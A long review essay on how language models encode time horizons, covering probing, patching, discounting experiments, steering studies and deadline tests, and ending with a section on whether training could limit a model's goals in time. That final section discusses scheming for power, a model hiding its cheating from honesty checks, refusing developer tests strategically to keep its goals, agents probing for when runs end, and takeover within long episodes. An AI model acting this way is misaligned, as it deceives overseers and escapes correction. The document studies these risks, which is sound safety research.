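The researchers then patched components one at a time. In the Qwen, Llama and Pythia models, between 72% and 100% of the MLPs had an effect above their threshold. Because so many MLPs passed, the test does little to identify which of them handle time. It was more selective for attention heads, of which only 2.9% to 9.8% passed in the Qwen and Llama models.

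Few of the heads with the most readable time information were also among those that affected the output most. Gupta and Shenk listed the top ten heads by each measure. On explicit sentences, the two lists shared one head in Qwen3 1.7B and none in the other six models. On implicit sentences, the largest overlap was three heads, in Gemma.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the models have between 208 and 1,600 heads, and two random lists of ten would usually have none in common. Probes also reached a median accuracy of 93% to 98% on individual heads, so the top ten barely stood out from the rest. Correlations over all heads are more informative, and these were weak but positive, between 0.04 and 0.31. How well a head encodes time is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for the output.

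Cacioli found a related mismatch for numbers. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where the logarithmic scale was still indistinct, changing the size direction affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as changing a random direction. In a later layer, where the scale was clearest, changing the size direction had only 1.2 times the effect of changing a random one.

### How to look for a boundary

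A method for finding boundaries already exists for numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The question was whether the vectors for two numbers are further apart when a boundary lies between them than their sizes alone would predict. One formula uses only the logarithms, and the other adds a fixed amount λ for crossing the boundary:

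d(i, j) = |log x_i − log x_j| + λ · [i and j are on different sides]

The second formula fitted better in all six models, and in every layer of the main comparison, with the boundary at 10, where numbers gain a second digit. Crossing the boundary explained an average of 5% to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the model, beyond what the logarithms explained. The improvement was larger with the boundary at 100.

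Adding a boundary does not always improve the fit. A boundary at 15, where nothing special happens, made it worse, as did one at 22°C, roughly where English speakers might stop calling the weather cold and start calling it hot. The boundaries at 10 and 100 thus seem to come from how people write numbers. They do not depend on an extra token, since Llama 3 encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still has the boundary at 10.

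A similar experiment on time would need many closely spaced delays, especially between a week and a year. It should compare the models' full vectors, or use a probe that predicts the delay itself instead of a label.

Delays in days gain a digit at 100 days, and many people switch from months to years at 12 months, so a jump in the model's representation at either point might reflect only how the delay is written. The experiment should therefore express each delay in several units. If the jump at 100 days disappears when the same delays are written in weeks, it comes from the digits. If it stays at the same delay in every unit, it more likely reflects the length of the delay.

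What counts as near or far also depends on the event. Two months is a long wait for a parcel but a short one for a new railway. If a model switches from near to far at a different delay for each kind of event, averaging over scenarios will blur many sharp jumps into one smooth rise. The ten averages that Gupta and Shenk used could hide boundaries in this way, so a new study should fit each kind of event separately before combining the results.

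For each kind of event, researchers could try the boundary at every delay, choose the delay that improves the fit most, and test that choice on new sentences. Repeating the search on artificial readings without a jump would show how large an improvement chance alone can produce. If λ stayed near zero at every delay, the experiment would put an upper limit on the size of any jump it had missed.

An intervention could then test whether the model uses a boundary. Suppose the fits put one at six months. The researchers would replace the time component of a four-month delay with that of an eight-month delay, which crosses the boundary, and the time component of a one-month delay with that of a two-month delay, which does not. Both changes double the delay, so they are equally large on a logarithmic scale. If the first changed the model's output much more than the second across several wordings,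 and no other doubling had such a large effect, the model would be treating six months as a boundary.

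## Whether the distinction between near and distant future guides a model's choices

A model could represent near and distant times differently without its choices depending on the difference. Economists and psychologists study how people weigh time by offering them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, known as an intertemporal choice. People tend to favour the present. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that researchers have not yet fully studied whether AI assistants do the same.

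### How delay reduces value

A standard formula for human choices is hyperbolic discounting:

V = r / (1 + kt)

Here r is the reward, t is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth now. The discount rate k measures impatience, and a reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k.

Estimates of k often come from a questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. The delays are given in days, so k is a rate per day. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite a value of about 0.013 for people who do not use drugs. For them, 100 dollars in 180 days is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 180), or about 30 dollars today. If k were 0.005, it would be worth about 53 dollars. If 0.013 were a yearly rate, it would be worth more than 99 dollars today, which would mean these people were extraordinarily patient.

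The discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. At a k of 0.013, 50 dollars today is worth more than 100 dollars in 180 days. If both payments are a year further away, the 100 dollars is worth more, at about 12.40 dollars compared with 8.70. The curve is smooth, so this reversal doesn't require a boundary between the near and distant future.

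Hyperbolic discounting would also follow from a roughly logarithmic code for delay, like the one that Gupta and Shenk describe. Suppose a model placed each delay at log(1 + kt) and value shrank by the same proportion with every equal step along this scale. A reward would then be worth

r · e^(−log(1 + kt)) = r / (1 + kt)

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest describing a model's discounting in terms of its internal geometry instead of the stated delay, but they have not yet done so.

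### Patient by one test, impatient by another

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to four models.

| Respondent | k per day | Value today of 100 dollars in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 18 dollars |
| People who do not use drugs | 0.013 | 30 dollars |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | 69 dollars |
| Qwen3 8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 78 dollars |

By this measure, the models are far more patient than people, but a second method gave a different result. For each question, the researchers kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model changed its answer. With this method, Qwen3 4B had a median k of 0.018, which is above the human value and seven times its questionnaire score. For Qwen3 8B, the search found a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

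Asking the smaller model to reason before answering made its choices stranger. It chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, and its reasoning mentioned its "immediate needs". In the role of a person in treatment for heroin use, it switched from "now" to "later" between 924 and 925 dollars, although its reasoning supported taking the money now both times. In the same role, Qwen3 8B chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars immediately.

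Other models are inconsistent too. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra reward for waiting grows and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. A single discount rate therefore describes these models poorly, and a model that seems "patient" may seem so mainly because of how it was tested.

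### Where the choice takes shape

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used five methods to find the parts of a model that produce its preference. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3 4B that always answers without a separate chain of reasoning. The gradient estimates in the table approximate the effect of patching each component without actually patching it.

| Method | Task | Where the signal is strongest |
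|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Telling short-term from long-term answers | Layer 26 |
| Gradient estimates | Choosing between such answers | Attention near layer 24, MLPs in layers 31 to 35 |
| Gradient estimates | Choosing between investments with stated delays | Attention in layers 19 to 24, MLP in layer 31 |
| Activation patching | Choosing between investments with stated delays | Attention in layers 24 and 21, MLPs in layers 35 and 31 |
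| Activation patching | Classifying a goal as short-term or long-term | Attention in layer 24, MLPs in layers 18 and 8 to 11 |

Four of the five methods point to layers 17 to 35, but that range is more than half of the network's 36 layers, so the agreement narrows the search only a little. Every method except probing identifies the attention heads in layer 24, which is a more specific finding. In the investment task, corrupting the output of these heads removed on average about 56% of the difference between the model's preferences on two contrasting prompts.

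These layers may handle choices between two answers in general. Both tasks end in such a choice, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that this could explain the overlap. The goals in the classification task, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city, differ in ambition as well as time. But the investment prompts contain no language about ambition, so layer 24 cannot merely be detecting it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that a probe in layers 19 to 31 detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of maths steps contained errors, so these layers hold information about much more than time.

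### From a graded horizon to a choice between two options

The researchers then examined how this model's vectors change from when it reads a time horizon to when it chooses an option. They used 4,588 investment prompts, some with no horizon and the rest with horizons from one second to five centuries, and plotted the vectors along the directions in which they varied most.

The horizons form clusters in order of length, but the direction of that order changes within the prompt. Short horizons lie at the negative end of the main axis at one point and at the positive end at another. The direction becomes stable where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Four tokens mark this change of turn: a marker that closes the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, and the word "assistant".

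At the first of these tokens, the vectors are ordered by time horizon, but prompts that will lead to short-term and long-term choices overlap heavily. By the word "assistant", the two groups are clearly separate. The output of the attention heads changes in a similar way over the four tokens, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention turns the graded horizon into a preference for one of the two options.

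The plots support this account less strongly than they seem to. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test the separation statistically, and they warn that a two-dimensional plot of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort shapes. The two groups are also already separate at the word "assistant" in the early layers, although the study places the decision in layers 18 to 24. The first layer's only input is individual tokens and their positions, so such an early separation probably reflects wording that predicts the choice, such as the stated horizon, rather than a finished decision.

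Patching provides stronger evidence that the horizon affects the choice. In one pair of prompts, the model chooses between 20,000 dollars in six months and 500,000 dollars in ten years. It takes the smaller sum when the prompt states a horizon of eight months and the larger sum when the prompt states no horizon. The researchers copied the residual stream from the first prompt into the second at the last token before the choice. This had little effect at layer 20 but almost completely restored the short-term choice by layer 24.

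Any question with two possible answers should produce two groups shortly before the model answers, so the split into two groups is not evidence of a boundary between the near and distant future.

### A deadline that one option cannot meet

A model might take a deadline into account without using it correctly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by offering 30 models either 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum (100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars) in ten years. Most prompts told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. If that horizon is one, two or five years, the larger sum arrives too late, so the only sensible choice is the 20,000 dollars.

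Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the horizon, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the framing of the scenario. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Horizon | Sensible answer | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 0% | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
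| 2 years | 0% | 50% | 82% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 0% | 53% | 92% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 97% |

At horizons of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always chose whichever option came first, which made it seem to be guessing. Swapping the two options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases, while the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

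The original Qwen3 4B's errors increased more gradually. As the horizon lengthened from six months to ten years, the model chose the ten-year option more often, as if it were picking the delay closest to the horizon. The midpoint between the two delays is 5.25 years on a linear scale and about 2.2 years on a logarithmic scale. The model began choosing the ten-year option more than half the time at a horizon of just under a year, which is closer to the logarithmic midpoint. However, it also chose the larger sum 99% of the time when no horizon was stated, and this general preference could have moved the switch to a shorter horizon.

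Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, made the sensible choice in 95 to 100% of cases at horizons of one to five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by following a fixed rule of choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years. They note that at 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time, two smaller Claude models chose based on the order of the options.

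A switch at ten years could reflect a fixed rule, but a model that compared the dates correctly would also switch then, because the larger sum always arrived after ten years. Moving that payment to four years would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that compares dates should then switch at four years, while one with a fixed rule would still switch at ten.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's vectors put time horizons in order from seconds to centuries, but the model does not always use this information well when choosing. Its choices do change with the horizon. It took the ten-year option 96% of the time when given no horizon and never when given a horizon of six months. Part of this could be word matching, since "6 months" also appears in one of the options. But with a horizon of three months, which matches neither option, it still took the ten-year option only 8% of the time. Some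 information about the horizon therefore seems to affect the choice, but the model does not reliably check whether a payment will arrive in time.

### Steering the preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average vector for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers at layer 26, where their probe was 99.2% accurate. They added this vector at various layers while the model scored pairs of answers to 20 new questions.

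The best setting, at layer 22, multiplied the typical per-token probability of the long-term answer, relative to the short-term one, by about 3.4. With a steering strength of 20, the same vector raised the score from 0.17 to about 0.7 when added at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26 itself. The difference makes sense if the attention heads in layers 21 and 24 help form the preference, since a vector added at layer 26 comes too late to affect them.

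In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested steering in the 64-layer model Qwen3 32B. They took 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer containing time words, and averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens of each answer. The steering vector is the difference between the long-term and short-term averages. Used as a probe, it correctly classified 96% of new answers with time words, but only 77% of answers without them.

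They tested the vector on new questions of the same kind and on choices between money now and more money later. The choices covered 12 delays from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering in each direction.

| Steering | Long-term answers chosen (layer 44) | Later sum worth as much as 100 dollars now (layer 40) |
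|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term | 33.7% | 834 dollars |
| None | 76.8% | 267 dollars |
| Towards long-term | 93.1% | 112 dollars |

The sums are geometric means over the 12 delays. Random vectors of the same strength and perpendicular to the steering vector changed the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 percentage points. On the money questions, their effects were smaller and did not consistently follow the sign of the steering.

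Steering changed the model's choices on the money questions mostly at long delays. At ten years, the later sum had to be more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering for the model to choose it. A change in the discount rate would produce this pattern. Under hyperbolic discounting, the later sum has to be 1 + kt times the immediate one, where k is the discount rate and t is the delay, so a change in k has more effect as t grows. A simple push towards saying "now" should have affected choices at short delays as well.

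In the first task, the added vector at full strength was 36% to 63% as long as the model's own vectors. The results therefore show that the direction can change choices, but not that it normally determines them.

The two steering studies also differ on whether steering works best before or after the best layer for probing. In the smaller model, steering worked best several layers before it. In the larger model, steering changed the most choices at layer 44, but the steering direction worked best as a probe at layer 24 for answers with time words and at layer 32 for answers without them. Mráz and Shenk do not claim that any one layer is best. They used a separate vector for each layer, whereas Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the vector from layer 26 throughout.

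No one seems to have published an independent replication of either study. Justin Shenk co-authored both, as well as the study of delays by Gupta and Shenk. Avigya Paudel, who co-authored the study of the smaller model, also helped prepare the data for the study of the larger one.

### Time or style

One question in the Qwen3 32B study is what the first priority should be when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage before it spreads, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture to prevent a recurrence, though work on both could start on the same day. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers are often more abstract, systemic and preventive, while short-term answers are more local, reactive and practical. A direction learned from such pairs may therefore reflect style as well as time.

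The study of the smaller model has the same problem. Its pairs without time words contrast, for example, fixing with building or tactics with strategy. The probe was already about 80% accurate at the first layer, which suggests that much of the difference lies in individual words. Near its best layer, the probe was also more than 95% accurate on answers with time words. But those answers can differ in style too, as when one option is products to ship this quarter and the other is technologies that will matter in 20 years.

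When Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the model's free writing, its style changed. Long-term steering added words such as "resilient" and "future-ready", while short-term steering produced advice to stay calm and deal with urgent matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how long-term each answer was, using criteria that included signs of "immediate triage" or "systemic redesign". A change in style alone could therefore have improved the score.

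The money questions are the best evidence that the direction also affects how the model weighs time, because they contain little besides amounts of money and delays. But steering might change the answers by making the model sound like a prudent adviser, who would often recommend waiting.

The same doubt applies to a test on travel planning. Moderate long-term steering helped Qwen3 32B pass more of the commonsense checks on its itineraries, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering made it pass fewer. A trip of a few days does not involve the distant future, so more systematic answers could explain the improvement just as well as a longer time horizon.

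The explicit sentences written for Gupta and Shenk avoid much of this problem because they differ only in the time phrase. Deleting that phrase leaves the same neutral sentence in about 97% of cases. The instructions for generating the sentences also banned words such as "urgent" and "strategic". However, Gupta and Shenk did not test whether steering along the direction they derived from these sentences changes a model's choices. Testing that direction on the money questions would show how much of the effect remains when the training sentences differ only in time.

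Another test would pair each style with the opposite time, such as redesigning a filing system this afternoon and patching a leaking pipe in ten years. A probe that mainly detects style would label the redesign long-term and the patch short-term.

Neither test would show whether a model uses its internal code for the time horizon when it chooses, because steering could simply make long-term options more attractive. The deadline test could distinguish these explanations if researchers took a model that passes it and replaced the internal code for "two years" with the code for "twenty years", leaving the text unchanged. A model that uses the code to work out which payments arrive in time should switch to the ten-year payment, then return to the 20,000 dollars when the ten-year payment is moved to thirty years. A model with only a general preference for long-term options would still choose the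 larger sum after that move.

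## Whether a model's goals could stop at a point in time

A deadline in a prompt limits which results count towards a single choice. Training could build a similar limit into a model's goals, so that nothing it predicts will happen after a certain time affects what it does. In this debate, a model "cares" about a consequence if predicting that consequence changes its choices.

A model whose goals stopped at a point in time would have little reason to scheme. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs. This plan makes sense only if the AI cares about what happens after its behaviour has been scored in training.

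### What an episode is

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model act, score the results, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action in which consequences directly count towards the model's reward or punishment in training. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, because consequences that occur after training ends cannot affect the adjustments.

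People often use "episode" more loosely than Carlsmith does, for a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation. Training may still reward a model for looking beyond that unit. For example, transformers can learn to prepare information at one token because it will help at later ones, so predicting a single token is not an episode in Carlsmith's sense.

The point in time where a model's goals stop can be hard to find. In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith discusses, an agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and set it to ignore rewards on later days. Of the five agents in a plot that Carlsmith reprints, three learned to take the point, but two learned to give the 10 points almost 90% of the time.

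A reader's comment on Carlsmith's text calls the concept of an episode confused, and Carlsmith admits it is hard to define precisely. A company that can't wait years to see its profits might reward a model now for actions that look likely to raise them. The best-scoring model may be one that pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith still counts this as a goal beyond the episode, because the reward depends on someone's prediction of the profits, not on the profits themselves.

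### The argument from model time

Carlsmith's argument about time has six steps:

1. Training directly rewards or punishes a model only for consequences within the episode.
2. An episode is a stretch of calendar time.
3. A model that tracks time during training may count it in other units, such as steps in a simulation, tokens or forward passes (single runs of the network).
4. These units have no fixed length in calendar time. Training can pause and restart, a simulation can run faster or slower, and a user can take a day to reply.
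5. A goal stays within the episode only if the model stops caring about consequences by the time the episode ends.
6. A model that counts in other units, or has no clear sense of time while its goals form, is therefore more likely to end up with a goal that reaches beyond the episode.

Carlsmith presents the last step as a general impression. The mismatch alone does not establish it, since a limit in the wrong units could also expire too early. But training would correct a model that stopped caring halfway through the episode, because it would miss rewards in the second half. A model that cared for too long would lose reward only if it gave up something within the episode for something later.

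A goal may also have no time limit. Carlsmith suggests that goals lack one by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why models might care about what happens after an episode, adds that collecting stamps indefinitely is a simpler goal than collecting them until 11:59 pm today. If training favours simple goals, it may favour goals without a limit. Simplicity is little help in predicting how long any limit would be, and Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

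The argument applies best to a model that does not yet know it is in training. A model with that knowledge, which researchers call situational awareness, might work out how its own units relate to calendar time.

### A budget of 100 clicks

One of Carlsmith's examples is an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks. Suppose 100 clicks take ten minutes in training, and the developer scores the result at the end. In deployment, the assistant has to wait for replies and approvals, so 100 clicks take two days.

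| Limit the model has learned | When it stops caring in training | When it stops caring in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clicks | After 10 minutes | After 2 days |
| 10 minutes | After 100 clicks | Before the second click |
| None | Never | Never |

If every training task ran at the same speed, developers might see no difference between these models until deployment. Varying the speed in training would help distinguish the first two. In deployment, the goal of the model with the click limit covers two days of consequences, 288 times as long as the period scored in training, so it extends beyond the training episode but still has an end. If the developer continued training on the two-day tasks, the episode would last two days and the goal would fit within it again.

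A limit on how many clicks a model can make may not limit how far ahead its goal extends. The model could learn that it can act only 100 times, and its goal could still cover what the last click leads to a month later. Carlsmith makes the same point about a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. When the time is up, it may still have the goal of getting the problem solved.

Reinforcement learning itself often counts in steps. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, gives the standard formula for the return of an action at step t, which determines how strongly basic forms of training reinforce that action:

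G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

A discounted return is the sum of the rewards r at each future step, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value, whether those steps take ten minutes or two days. A model that learned the goal of maximizing this return would discount future rewards by the number of steps. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode instead, so every action in the episode has the same return.

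### What a logarithmic scale would imply

A model could also learn a limit in hours or days, and the limit's precision would then depend on how the model represents such times. The models that Gupta and Shenk tested represented delay on a roughly logarithmic scale. If the scale stayed logarithmic at short ranges, one hour and one day would be as far apart as one year and 24 years, because both pairs differ by a factor of 24. Ten minutes and two days would be as far apart as one year and 288 years.

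A logarithmic code of this kind would easily separate a ten-minute limit from a two-day one, but its error would grow with the length of the limit. If the noise were 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.26, a ten-minute limit would blur into a range from about 8 to 12.6 minutes, and a ten-year limit into a range from about 8 to 12.6 years. A goal meant to end with a long project would therefore have a much less precise end than one meant to end with a short task.

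Nobody has shown that the scale extends to delays as short as one hour or ten minutes. Gupta and Shenk's graded data begin at one day. Their ten delays cover 5.26 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the line would have to extend another 1.38 units to reach one hour and 2.16 to reach ten minutes. Cacioli's durations began at one second, but the scale did not carry over from one unit of time to another.

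Both studies also concern times stated in a text. A model could represent "in two days" perfectly and still have no information about whether two days have passed.

### What models can tell about elapsed time

A model's ordinary input doesn't show how much time passes between tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The model cannot detect which of these it is running on.

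Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models did not correlate significantly with the true durations. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task labelled as harder was the faster one, so it was probably judging by difficulty. When asked after finishing, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that had taken 10 minutes.

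Models can use text length to judge which of two answers took longer to write. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* gave six models pairs of answers to the same question and told them that one model had written both at a constant speed. The models correctly picked the answer that had taken longer 67% to 92% of the time. The paper then added token counts and timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. The two smallest models chose correctly only 13% and 16% of the time, while two models trained to reason did so 94% and 99% of the time. Because the task compares finished answers, it does not show that a model keeps track of time while it writes.

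Newer agents keep to a requested time much better, at least when they can check a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, including coding, research and exam questions. They asked each agent to work for a set time, to forecast how long it would need when no time was set, and, on 23 of the tasks, to say afterwards how long it had taken.

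| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in keeping to the requested time | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical error in recall without time cues | 2.6× | 5.4× | 2.6× |

Astra was far better at keeping to a given time than at predicting how long a task would take. All the agents could check the time, so the first three rows mostly measure how they used a clock. On one hard question, Fable had 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then answered at 15 minutes. Except on open-ended work, Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever time was requested, which looks more like stopping when the task is done than stopping at a set time.

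Ofengenden and Andriushchenko write that a language model "has no internal clock". The recall test supports this but does not prove it. Sol's typical error was only 1.07× with timestamps and other cues in view, and 5.4× without them. But the step that removed those cues also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which gave them a record of how much they had thought. Losing that record probably matters most on exam questions, where there is little other activity to go by. Excluding those questions reduced the errors to between 1.4× and 2.0×.

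*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examines agents that have to decide whether information from an earlier turn is still up to date. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, such agents keep making mistakes even when timestamps show them how much time has passed.

Agents also have trouble with budgets. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, at each step of a task, upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stronger agents were only somewhat more aware of their budgets, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness, although training could improve this awareness. Probes for remaining length likewise recover only a rough estimate from a model's vectors. These tests concern how much is left to do, and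 a model might still be able to count the clicks it has already made.

For finished models, the measurements support steps 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument. Without outside cues, these models judge elapsed time badly, and neither token counts nor task difficulty can be reliably converted into seconds. None of these studies followed a model's goals as they formed in training or tested how far ahead those goals reach, so step 6 is still an inference.

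Access to a clock weakens that inference somewhat, since an agent like Astra could probably keep to a calendar limit if its goal had one. But an agent could stop work on time and still care about the result. Agents may also look for time information that nobody gave them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026), which reports that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end.

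### Goals that need no clock

A goal can be confined to an episode without having a time limit. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to. Such a model does not need to track minutes or tokens to pursue its goal, because honesty is a property of the answer itself. A model that tracks time poorly could therefore still have goals that do not extend beyond the episode.

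Motivations that apply to actions themselves, and not to their long-term outcomes, may matter most for safety. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safe instruction-following depends mainly on one of these, the motivation to reject rogue actions.

The example shows that such goals are possible, but not that training will produce them. Developers also reward outcomes, such as a working program or a profitable company, and a model could care about both honesty and outcomes. Carlsmith notes that developers might rely on a model's honesty to restrain a long-term goal without being able to tell whether they had made the model honest.

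### Whether training removes longer goals

A model can lose reward by pursuing a goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. It gets no credit, and training makes such letters less likely. Even a model that solves the problem may waste effort on consequences that don't affect its reward.

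Developers can test for goals that extend beyond the episode. If a model may have learned to collect gold coins over all time, they can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism about a model that does not yet have situational awareness.

There are two replies. First, if the two goals rarely conflict in training, the longer-term one loses little reward and may survive. Second, a model that understands the test might turn down the later coins to keep its goal, and the developers then could not infer from its refusal how far ahead it cares.

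*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a later essay, applies this reasoning to models that want reward itself. It argues that training penalizes caring about other episodes mainly when episodes affect one another. For example, developers may ask a model in a separate episode whether it cheated on a task, and reward it for confessing honestly. A model that wanted future copies to keep using the trick might hide the cheating, and would then lose reward. Current training seems to contain few such interactions, though the essay predicts more of them.

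If a model seeks reward, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that it cares only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it cares about later episodes and strategically protects that goal, and a 20% chance that it cares about later episodes without protecting that goal. These numbers are personal judgments, not based on experiments. The essay also describes a model that cares about other episodes, but only those in the near future. Such a model would not resist changes to its goals, because the effects would come too late to matter to it.

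### A code for time is not a motive

A model needs some representation of a time to act on a limit at that time, but having that representation does not mean its goals are limited. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represented time horizons in order but still often chose a payment that would arrive after the deadline. In the models Gupta and Shenk studied, the attention heads that best encoded time were mostly not the ones with the largest effect on the output.

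A graded code can still produce a sharp limit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks show, but training penalized wrong line breaks. Training often doesn't penalize a model for having goals that extend past the end of an episode, so it is less likely to produce a sharp limit there.

### Limits that developers set, and limits that move

Developers could try to limit a model's concerns to a period shorter than one episode. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method that rewards each action for how useful it looks in the long run, but not for what later steps achieve. The method prevented models from learning some multi-step ways of cheating that ordinary training produced. Redwood Research suggests that the method could favour a model that cares only about the return of its current action. Such a model would be safer in one respect, since it could hardly seize power with a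 single action. But the method could also produce a mixture of other drives.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, regardless of when they occur. If a model treated its whole deployment as one episode, it might have time for a takeover even though it cared about nothing after the episode ended.

Longer training episodes could have a similar effect. A model that learns from month-long tasks gets no direct reward for caring about the next century, but Carlsmith thinks it would be somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. It would have had more practice thinking about distant consequences and might predict them better.

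A time limit on a model's goals might also disappear when the model reflects on them. Redwood Research argues that if a model has mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones, the long-term goals may prevail, because a short-term goal gives the model less reason to preserve that goal. Carlsmith is less sure that reflection would favor long-term goals, since people who reflect on their values still often choose short-term ones.
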